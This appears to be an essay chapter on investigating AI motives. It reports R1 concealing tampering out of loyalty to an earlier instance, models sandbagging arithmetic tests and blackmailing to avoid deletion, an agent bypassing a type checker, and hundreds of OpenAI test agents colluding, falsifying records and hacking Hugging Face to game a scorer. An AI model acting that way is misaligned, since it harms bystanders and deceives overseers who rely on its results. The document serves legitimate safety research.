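The two rows about damage to the company are the most relevant to the principal. Telling Kimi K2.5 that disclosure would damage the company should have made disclosure more common if the model wanted to harm the company, and less common if it was trying to protect it. The rate hardly changed, so the harm seems to be a foreseen side effect. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the added sentence may have given the model little new information. In the original version, the model sometimes already reasoned that disclosure would kill the deal.

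Removing the ethical content had the largest effect of any single change, but 35% of runs still included a disclosure, so other motives must have contributed. Some of them had a visible effect only after the investigators removed stronger ones. In the original version, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden reduced disclosure only from 65% to 59%. In a version with several motives removed, including the concern that the email was misleading, the same move reduced it from 19% to 3%. The bomber in the previous section who wanted two people dead presents the same problem, because either reason was sufficient and he would still have acted if only one were removed.

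The recipient mattered even more than the ethical content. When only the recipient changed, Kimi K2.5 disclosed the abuses in 88% of emails to the board, 65% to new investors and 56% to a company considering a purchase. It did so in 29% of emails to a reporter, 23% to a regulator, 16% to an internal newsletter and 11% to landlords.

Singh and Kroiz conclude that the model wanted to protect people who were about to make a financial decision without the facts. A model that objected to the surveillance and wanted the public to know should have told the reporter more often than the investors. However, the model may also have told outsiders less often because it was reluctant to leak an internal document. A board has the power to stop the abuse as well as a financial interest in hearing about it. The differences between recipients therefore make a desire for publicity unlikely, but they don't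 fully distinguish a desire to protect people from a sense of who ought to know.

### Stated reasons and causal reasons

Singh and Kroiz also asked Kimi K2.5 to justify each change it made to the email, so that they could compare its account with these results. When it disclosed the abuses, it cited protection of investors in 100% of runs, legal compliance in 97% and ethical concerns in 84%. In the interventions, however, removing the ethical content had the largest effect, reducing disclosure by 30 percentage points, compared with 11 for removing the risk to investors and 9 for adding an assurance of lawfulness.

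One reason for the difference is that a model can list every consideration that supports a decision, even those that contributed little to it. When the investigators made it rank its motives, human rights usually came first, which matched the results of the interventions. Singh and Kroiz also suggest that the model overstates reasons that sound like obligations.

Interventions that remove a motive are also biased, because they understate its importance when another motive can produce the same action. Suppose that concern for investors and concern for human rights would each lead to disclosure half the time, independently of the other. Together they lead to disclosure 75% of the time. Removing either lowers the rate by only 25 points, to 50%, even though each is sufficient on its own in half of all runs. A stated reason can therefore be sincere and important even if removing it changes little.

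Changes can also affect more than investigators intend. Replacing surveillance of people with surveillance of vehicles eliminated mentions of human rights from the model's justifications, but 26% of the justifications still mentioned ethics, so the intervention was incomplete. In a version about forced relocation, a general assurance that everything was lawful reduced disclosure from 62% to 33%, while citing specific laws reduced it only to 46%. Singh and Kroiz don't know why the vaguer assurance reduced disclosure more.

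Self-reports can also depend on how the investigator asks. After Kimi K2 Thinking had cheated in the number game, it defended reading the file as legitimate about 80% of the time, but it never did so when the investigators described the same behaviour in the third person. This looks like rationalization, so a confession or a denial may reflect how the question was asked more than the original motive.

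### Why DeepSeek R1 concealed tampering

DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model from another Chinese company. In Singh and Kroiz's test, R1 found a note from an earlier instance of itself. The earlier instance wrote that it had replaced difficult questions with easy ones so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 then had to report whether it had seen anything suspicious, and it answered no in 46.9% of runs.

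R1 might have thought that the question didn't cover the note. To check, the investigators changed the note to say that the earlier instance had tampered with the test for fun. R1 then concealed the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs, so it understood that the note was relevant. The result also rules out unconditional loyalty to earlier instances.

They then kept the reason about weapons but attributed the tampering to a whistleblowing developer. R1's concealment rate fell to 7.4%, while other models' rates fell by half at most. If R1 had been acting only on an objection to autonomous weapons, changing who did the tampering should have made little difference.

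R1's reasoning suggests that the drop occurred because R1 was trying to stay consistent with its earlier instance. In one run it wrote that "we must be consistent with the previous instance's actions", and it often used such remarks to settle a long deliberation. R1 also expressed doubts about the note less often in runs with the earlier instance (12.2%) than in runs with the developer (16.6%), but this difference is too small to explain the drop.

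To test whether this reasoning affected R1's behaviour, the investigators made the model rewrite any sentence about the earlier instance until it produced one about something else. Concealment fell from 46.9% to 33%, so these sentences contributed to the behaviour, but most of the concealment remained without them.

R1's wish to be consistent also needed encouragement from the note, which ended with the earlier instance hoping that its reader would understand. Concealment fell considerably when the investigators removed that line or replaced it with advice to make an independent decision, so "loyalty to itself" would overstate R1's motive. R1 might have reasoned that it shared the earlier instance's values, or it might just have copied a precedent. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

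### Shortcuts without a cover-up

Showing that a model acted intentionally doesn't show that it knew its principal would object. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* treats these as separate questions in a case from the 2026 paper. Kimi K2 Thinking had to add a type checker, a tool that finds certain programming errors, to existing code and then save its work. The code already contained many errors, so the checker blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model went against its instructions and found a way to save without fixing them all. It often remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

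The model took the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding effort. When asked about the task in the third person, it never advised leaving the errors alone, which it would be expected to do sometimes if it had misunderstood the instructions. Both results suggest that the model took the shortcut on purpose.

*Model Incrimination* tested whether Kimi K2 Thinking knew the user would disapprove of its shortcut by letting it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A model that wanted to hide a shortcut should prefer a narrow review after taking one. Kimi K2 Thinking showed no such preference. However, it may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to hide it. The paper therefore doesn't claim that the model thought its shortcut was acceptable.

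### Convergence without ground truth

Nobody knows the true motive in any of these cases, so the investigators can't check their answer. Instead, they rely on several kinds of evidence pointing to the same motive. This helps only if the methods are unlikely to fail in the same way. Results with a shared cause, like the deleted backup and the report that omitted the deletion, are only slightly stronger evidence together than one would be alone.

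Kimi K2.5's chain of thought, justifications and ranking of motives all consist of the model's own words, so their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than the agreement of any one of them with the interventions. For example, Kimi K2.5 disclosed the abuses to investors in 70 runs. When the investigators later asked why, and offered protecting the recipient or holding the company accountable as answers, it chose protection every time. These answers add some evidence to that from the recipient experiment, but they don't count as 70 separate pieces of evidence because the question was leading.

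Researchers can know in advance what a model is hiding by training the behaviour into it themselves. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and not to confess them. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a game in which auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed. In that game, methods that used only the models' inputs and outputs were largely ineffective, while methods that examined their internal workings did better but were fragile.

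This is a warning for model forensics, since Singh and Kroiz also used only inputs and outputs. Their task was easier in one respect, because they had already found the behaviour and only had to explain it. The institute's models hid their abilities unless given a password, which may not resemble how underperformance would arise on its own.

A closer test would use two models that do the same harmful thing for different reasons. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a trial version in which both models send money to an address one letter away from the right one. One model was instructed to misdirect the payment, while the other made the payment with the wrong address appearing throughout its context. A good forensic method should incriminate only the first model.

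### The dispute over o3

The arithmetic test, which Singh and Kroiz adapted from earlier research on scheming, led to a public disagreement. In the test, the model finds documentation stating that if it scores above 50%, developers will erase its knowledge of arithmetic instead of deploying it. R1 deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs, and OpenAI's o3 in 31.6%. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain these results, because only 5 of 432 runs fell below 50% when the documentation attached the penalty to scores below that threshold instead.

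R1's chain of thought showed that it was often unsure what the user wanted. According to the prompt, the user wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, but according to the documentation, a high score would prevent deployment. R1 sometimes concluded that it was supposed to fail, which is a less alarming explanation than self-preservation.

Singh and Kroiz designed two sets of changes to remove this confusion without telling the model to do well. One deleted the sentence about deployment, lengthened the documentation and marked the threat as a note for developers. The other put the threat in a record of past edits, with a note that the policy still applied but models weren't supposed to see it. A model that wanted to avoid the consequences still had the same reason to fail. With these changes, R1's rate fell to as low as 4.2% and o3's to zero. They concluded that ambiguous instructions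 fully explained both models' behaviour, although they were less confident about o3 because they couldn't see its full chain of thought.

A researcher who had worked on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, an earlier study of o3, disputed the explanation that o3 was simply reading the documentation as an instruction to fail. The earlier study had varied the consequence of a high score. o3 underperformed when the consequence was losing deployment or knowledge, but not when it was something unrelated. The researcher argued that if o3 were just following a perceived instruction, it should have failed in the other cases too.

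One of the forensics authors replied that only consequences about deployment clash with a prompt about deployment, so the confusion should arise only with those consequences. The objector then produced results from prompts that didn't mention deployment. Several of these prompts still led to significant underperformance when the threat concerned deployment or unlearning, and none did when it concerned something else. The forensics author accepted that this answered the point and withdrew the claim that confusion "fully" explained o3's behaviour.

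The objector and the forensics author still disagreed about how much the two sets of changes prove. The objector argued that some combination of changes will make almost any misbehaviour disappear, so its disappearance shouldn't exonerate a model. The forensics author answered that they had developed the changes on R1 to remove one specific source of confusion, then applied them to o3 without adjustment, and had not searched for such a combination.

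The two sets of results are compatible. If o3 underperforms only when it both has something to avoid and can read its instructions as permission, removing either condition will stop it. Singh and Kroiz make a similar distinction in the email case between motives and the conditions that enable a model to act on them. On this reading, ambiguity was necessary in their version of the test, but it wasn't the whole motive. The objector claimed only that avoiding the consequences explains at least part of o3's behaviour, and the evidence for that seems good. The case that R1 was confused is stronger than the case that o3 was, because R1's reasoning was visible and agreed with the results of the interventions. However, nobody had reported varying the consequences for R1 in the same way.

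### Simulated blackmail and the critics of scheming research

Anthropic had earlier found that leading models would take harmful actions, including blackmail and corporate espionage, in simulated workplaces. In the summer of 2026, it published a broader set of simulations. Its researchers wrote scenarios about deployments in which an agent's failure could plausibly do damage, then ran models through them with Petri, a tool that simulates long interactions. This is a good way to discover what models might do, but because the researchers were looking for harmful behavior, the results can't provide the prior probability of hostility that a principal would need to judge an ordinary deployment.

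Blackmail in such a simulation doesn't establish a motive either. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites work by Hopman and colleagues on models facing deletion. The prompt told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without this instruction, the blackmail rate of Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, fell from 86% to 18%. The instruction evidently caused much of the blackmail, though 18% is still a high rate. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in a model's reasoning had almost no effect on the blackmail rate.

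Scheming is the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers didn't intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that the ape researchers were too quick to see human traits in the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory, and that research on scheming risks the same faults. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that vague concepts, weak datasets and too few causal interventions lead researchers studying deception, sycophancy and other misbehaviour to read too much into what models do.

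*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can usually explain an animal's behaviour by feeding, fleeing, fighting or mating, but have no such list of motives for language models. It is also hard to catch a model acting against its stated beliefs in a conversation, where it only produces text. Agents that run commands provide better opportunities to observe this.

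The critics' demand for causal evidence is reasonable, and both sides of the o3 dispute were trying to meet it. The objection that models may have no coherent motives is harder to answer, because one part of a model might drive an action while another part represents disapproval of it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* defines a motive as a simple factor that helps explain behaviour across many situations, so a proposed motive can be tested by using it to predict behaviour. R1's preference for its earlier self passed such a test, since it also appeared when the reason for tampering was surveillance or the model's planned retirement. DeepSeek v3.2 was less consistent, favouring different sources for different reasons, and Singh and Kroiz wouldn't trust themselves to predict its behaviour in a new combination.

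Scepticism can also go too far. The researcher who defended the o3 study warned that models often convince themselves that the user wanted whatever they did, so an investigator who readily accepts confusion as an excuse will also accept it from a guilty model. The forensics cases don't show whether the methods would catch a guilty model, because none of them ended in a finding of deliberate malice. The AI Security Institute has itself continued to test for misalignment, and its *Investigating models for misalignment*, which covers evaluations of three Claude models, describes such tests as still at an early stage.

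### What good conduct in a test proves

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. In the email experiment, Kimi K2.5 mentioned in fewer than 10% of runs that it might be in a test, and it disclosed the abuses about as often in those runs as in the others. Singh and Kroiz suggest that it noticed the artificial setting without working out what the test was measuring. A commenter on their work suggested that the model might have recognized the test in nearly every run but mentioned it only in some. The two groups of runs would then behave alike because the model was equally aware of the test in both.

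Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that some Gemini models recognized which bad action a test was designed to detect and took it on purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated the situation as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. Bad conduct in a test is therefore weaker evidence of hostility if the model thought it was playing a part.

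A hostile model can behave well when it recognizes a test, just as a hostile player can imitate a friendly one. Suppose that one model in ten is hostile, and that a hostile model misbehaves in a fifth of the tests it doesn't recognize. If it recognizes none of the tests, 20 tests without misbehavior reduce the probability of hostility from 10% to about 0.1%. If there is instead a 50% chance that a hostile model recognizes every such test and behaves well, the same 20 results reduce the probability only to 5.3%, and a thousand more would barely change it. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) note in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* that no existing experimental model reliably recognizes such tests and behaves well in them, so researchers can't yet measure how serious the problem is.

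Rerunning a real task would avoid some of this artificiality, because the situation wasn't designed as a test. Investigators would need the agent's complete message history and a copy of its files as they were at the time. If the agent used outside services that have since changed, the investigators would also have to simulate those services' replies.

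## Investigating motives after a real incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Investigators could not rerun the events with one detail changed, so they had to infer the motive from the agents' messages, recorded actions and chains of thought.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' reasons. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both independent research organisations. OpenAI let the three work on its premises.

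### Agents with tasks they could not solve

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task names a program and one weakness in it, and the agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a secret string (a flag). Under the instructions, any other approach counted as a failure. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone, and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability.

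Wijk and colleagues estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the named weakness, contrary to what the test's developers intended. About 1,200 agents, most of them stuck on such tasks, found a way to leave one another messages. By July 13 they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

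According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The odds that a discussed task was one of the 198 were therefore about 47 times the odds for a task picked at random from the test.

This comparison is the closest thing in the case to an environment intervention, although nobody designed it as one. If the agents had simply liked breaking into things, the solvable tasks should have appeared on the board much more often. The comparison is imperfect because an agent stops once it solves its task, so it has less time to find the board.

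### Why stealing the answers doesn't explain the attack

Hugging Face hosts datasets that might have contained solutions to the tasks, so the obvious guess is that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Cotra has said she expected to find this when she began investigating.

But within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. OpenAI confirms that many agents kept working on the attack days after they had found the correct flag. One test of intention, described in an earlier section, is to guarantee an outcome and check whether the agent would still act. Here the agents had guaranteed the outcome themselves and attacked anyway, so wanting the answers can't have been necessary for the attack.

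The chains of thought show the missing reason. Some agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, as well as whether it was correct, so a computed flag would fail. They wanted to know how the scorer worked so they could get a pass anyway, and they hoped to find out from records of other test runs on Hugging Face.

They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have had full marks just by submitting it.

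This mistake would badly mislead an observer who saw only the agents' actions and knew the real scoring rule. The agents would seem not to care about their score, because a perfect score was available for days and they didn't take it. Inverse planning goes wrong in this way if it assumes that the agent's beliefs are accurate. To identify the motive, an investigator needs to know about the false belief, and the main evidence for it is in the agents' messages and reasoning.

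Some of the agents' actions also suggest that they held this belief about the scorer. Agents avoided looking at the computed flag for their own task, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look, because they thought having the flag in their records would disqualify them. An agent that only wanted the answer would have no reason to avoid seeing it. The agents had also spent most of their effort since the evening of July 9 on ways to fool the evaluation, and the attack developed from that work.

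One leading coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack after other agents found no connection between Hugging Face's systems and the test. That would fit the same motive, but the coordinator's record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

### Motives in the attackers' reasoning

Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag each agent with every motive it found.

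| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts do not clearly separate the two main motives, because at least 86 agents must have had both of the top two tags. The average agent had nearly four tags. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick one primary motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. This split is also uncertain, because an agent might have wanted those records to learn about scoring. The investigators did not have time to check the tags carefully.

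The 97 agents had read the same message board, where other agents had already explained the theory about the scorer, so their accounts are not independent evidence. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

Wijk and colleagues also conclude that the agents had a general inclination to help their "peers", although only 21 of the 100 got that tag. Most of the evidence for this inclination comes from the rest of the agents' work. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs.

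Many volunteers thought they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag, so they had little to lose. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero", and agreed. Another, more than 90% confident in the evidence for the flag it was about to submit, cancelled an experiment that would have helped the others because it might have spoiled its own result. Both decisions fit an agent that puts its own score first and helps others when it would lose little by doing so. There were exceptions, such as agents that stopped to help others while they still had a chance themselves, but the evidence for real self-sacrifice is weaker than the agents' language suggests.

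### The agents knew they had no permission

Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts to see whether the attacking agents thought they were doing what OpenAI wanted. Agents often acknowledged that their own or other agents' behaviour was unintended, and the researchers found no agent that thought the attack was part of the task. One agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

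The sample is small. If 5% of the attackers had believed they had permission, a random sample of 20 would miss all of them about 36% of the time. So a few of the 700 may have believed they had permission, but the typical attacker probably didn't.

Knowing this rarely stopped the agents from taking part. Of 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. They hoped to learn about the scorer and saw hundreds of others joining, and some had assignments. A researcher told the investigators that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain settings, which might explain why they treated requests from strangers as instructions. OpenAI describes an agent that paused after recognising that its user had asked it to attack the test program, not Hugging Face. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

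One agent refused to get involved after working out that another agent had probably uploaded malicious data to Hugging Face, perhaps to reach hidden records. This refusal is useful evidence about the others because it shows that an agent reading similar messages could recognise the attack as malicious and act on that.

Other agents took part but set limits on what they would do. One had gained the ability to restart or delete Hugging Face's running machines and held back because of the ethical risk, but it kept using stolen credentials. Another asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access. A third vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, though it appears to be the same agent that had first found the stolen credentials. An agent's willingness to break one rule evidently did not reliably predict whether it would break another.

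No agent is known to have alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. None looked for a way, so the lack of an obvious channel is at best a partial excuse.

### Which of the five explanations fits

The first section listed five explanations for a harmful act. The evidence here bears on each of them.

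| Explanation | Evidence from the attack |
|---|---|
| Harm was the aim | No sign of it in the agents' reasoning, and one attacker refrained from destruction |
| Harm was a means | Agents wanted a pass they had not earned, and private data that might help them get it |
| Harm was foreseen and accepted | Agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and continued |
| The agents made a mistake | They were wrong about the scorer, but apparently not about their permission |
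| Help went wrong | They tried to help one another, not OpenAI or Hugging Face |

The answer depends partly on whom we count as harmed. OpenAI, the principal, was running the test to learn what its models could do, and a false pass would have given it a wrong result. The agents weren't indifferent to that result, since their whole effort was aimed at producing it by misleading the scorer.

It is less clear whether the agents also meant to mislead people. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that reasoned about falsifying their records wanted to fool the automated scorer. They rarely reasoned about evading people, though a few wrote innocent-looking descriptions for malicious contributions to Hugging Face's code. But the problem of closeness arises again here, because OpenAI's staff rely on the scorer and an agent can hardly fool it without misinforming them.

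Hugging Face was a bystander. Some of its losses, such as the work of repairing its systems, didn't help the agents, so they look like harm that the agents accepted or didn't think about. The loss of private data is harder to classify, because the agents wanted to read data that Hugging Face wanted to keep private. The intrusion and the loss of privacy are nearly the same event, so it is hard to call one a means and the other a side effect.

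So the evidence fits poorly with harm as an aim, an honest mistake or misguided help, at least for the typical attacker. It doesn't settle whether the agents used harm as a means or merely accepted it, or what they ultimately wanted. They may have wanted a good score, or to finish the task whatever that took, or, by the end, to make the group more capable. Two thirds of the tagged agents were interested in credentials and infrastructure generally. Telling the agents that the scorer checked only the flag might have stopped the attack if they were trying to satisfy the scorer, but it wouldn't have if they had come to value access for its own sake.

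An investigator could tell these motives apart by giving some agents an accurate description of the scorer, giving others solvable tasks, and cutting others off from the message board. Nobody outside OpenAI can run these experiments on the internal model. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers can't either, because it deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and restricted research access to it.

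### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and each visit changed their understanding of the incident. They began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these 285 covered only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. The final set of about 1,300 transcripts covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between July 7 and July 13.

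Many of these transcripts run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so the three investigators couldn't read them all. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, using about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it didn't make clear that an agent's deceptive contribution was malicious. They also couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

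This makes the findings about what the agents didn't do less certain than the rest. The investigators' first search for deception missed the agents' tampering with their own records, which a later search found in nearly a hundred transcripts, so the first search is only modest evidence that the agents rarely tried to deceive people. If GPT-5.6 Sol judged the agents too charitably, it would also have made them look less hostile than they were.

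The agents had altered some of the records. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, which appeared to be small tests, and the investigators could not rule out larger changes that they had missed.

OpenAI also decided which questions the investigators could answer. It asked them to look only at July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues give June 26 as the formal starting date, but nearly all their data comes from that week in July. They did not investigate whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A principal would learn the most about an agent's type from the answer to the last question.

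OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they point out. They also admit that while drafting and editing the report, they considered whether it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. Some readers have objected that an investigation on such terms isn't independent. That criticism of the arrangement is fair, though the published findings are unflattering to OpenAI.

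### OpenAI's own explanation

According to OpenAI's post, most of the agents already had the correct flag and kept going because of what they believed about the scorer. OpenAI also describes agents "looking up solutions online" as a primary driver of the incident, which on its own sounds like the theory that they were stealing answers. OpenAI's account and the outside investigation's therefore differ mainly in emphasis. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they use much of the same data and the outside investigation informed OpenAI's analysis.

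OpenAI's technical report too generously describes the agents' actions as "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". Many of the agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible and were trying to get credit for solving them. "Byproduct" also suggests a side effect, but the agents chose the attack to get information.

OpenAI adds evidence from training, which the outside investigators could not examine. In May, an agent working on a spreadsheet task couldn't open the files it needed and tried to get around its restrictions to reach them. A few days later, another agent that was missing a different file left a note asking other agents to supply it. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded cheating that involved probing test systems, and that this cheating became more common over a training run that contributed to the internal model.

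This history makes a score-seeking motive more plausible than the July records alone could. The same behaviour appeared in different tasks, months before anyone had a theory about the ExploitGym scorer, and developers had in effect rewarded the agents for it. The history also suggests that a principal should expect the behaviour again wherever a task is impossible and the agent has no acceptable way to give up. But OpenAI has an interest in finding a cause that better training can fix, and outsiders haven't checked the training data.

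### Cotra's warning and the replies

Cotra's own conclusion was more alarming than the joint report's. She said the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She was impressed by the number of agents, their cooperation and the ambition of their plans. She thought they made little effort to hide from people only because they were focused on the scorer, and that agents with a different focus could have hidden much better. She also thought that within another six months, agents would probably be able to maintain a secret, unauthorised operation inside an AI company.

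One reader replied that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description, because the system was trying very hard to complete a task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it. Some put much of the blame on the test for giving hacking agents so many impossible tasks. Others asked how, step by step, a takeover was supposed to happen.

Cotra and the first of these critics mostly agree about the motive but disagree about how reassuring it is. It probably shouldn't reassure a principal much, because an agent that deceives a scorer to pass has the same reason to deceive a person whose approval decides whether it passes. But "more than halfway" is an impression rather than a measurement, and the incident doesn't show that the agents had plans beyond their tests.

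### What public reports can show about intent

Most people who try to judge an AI agent's intentions never see its records. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its agents' involvement on July 21. The scorer theory, which explains the attack, was not public then. Cotra read OpenAI's first announcement before starting work and still expected to find agents stealing answers.

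Collections of incidents from news stories and users' posts can show that agents break rules outside controlled experiments, what kinds of damage they do, and whether similar behaviour occurs at several companies. They can also suggest motives to test. For example, if many reported incidents began with an impossible task, researchers would have a reason to run experiments with impossible tasks.

A public account is sometimes detailed enough to explain a single case, as Alexey Grigorev's account of his lost database was. The PocketOS report provided less evidence, since it relied partly on the agent's own explanation.

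Counting public incident reports tells us little about how common harmful intentions are. People post about a deleted database but not about the thousands of jobs that went well, so the reports don't provide the prior probability that a principal needs. A rising count might mean that agents are behaving worse, that more people are using them, or that more people are posting about them. The attack on Hugging Face is also hard to count, because it was one incident with about 700 attackers who shared a message board and a mistaken belief. A collection of incidents would leave out the agent that refused to join.
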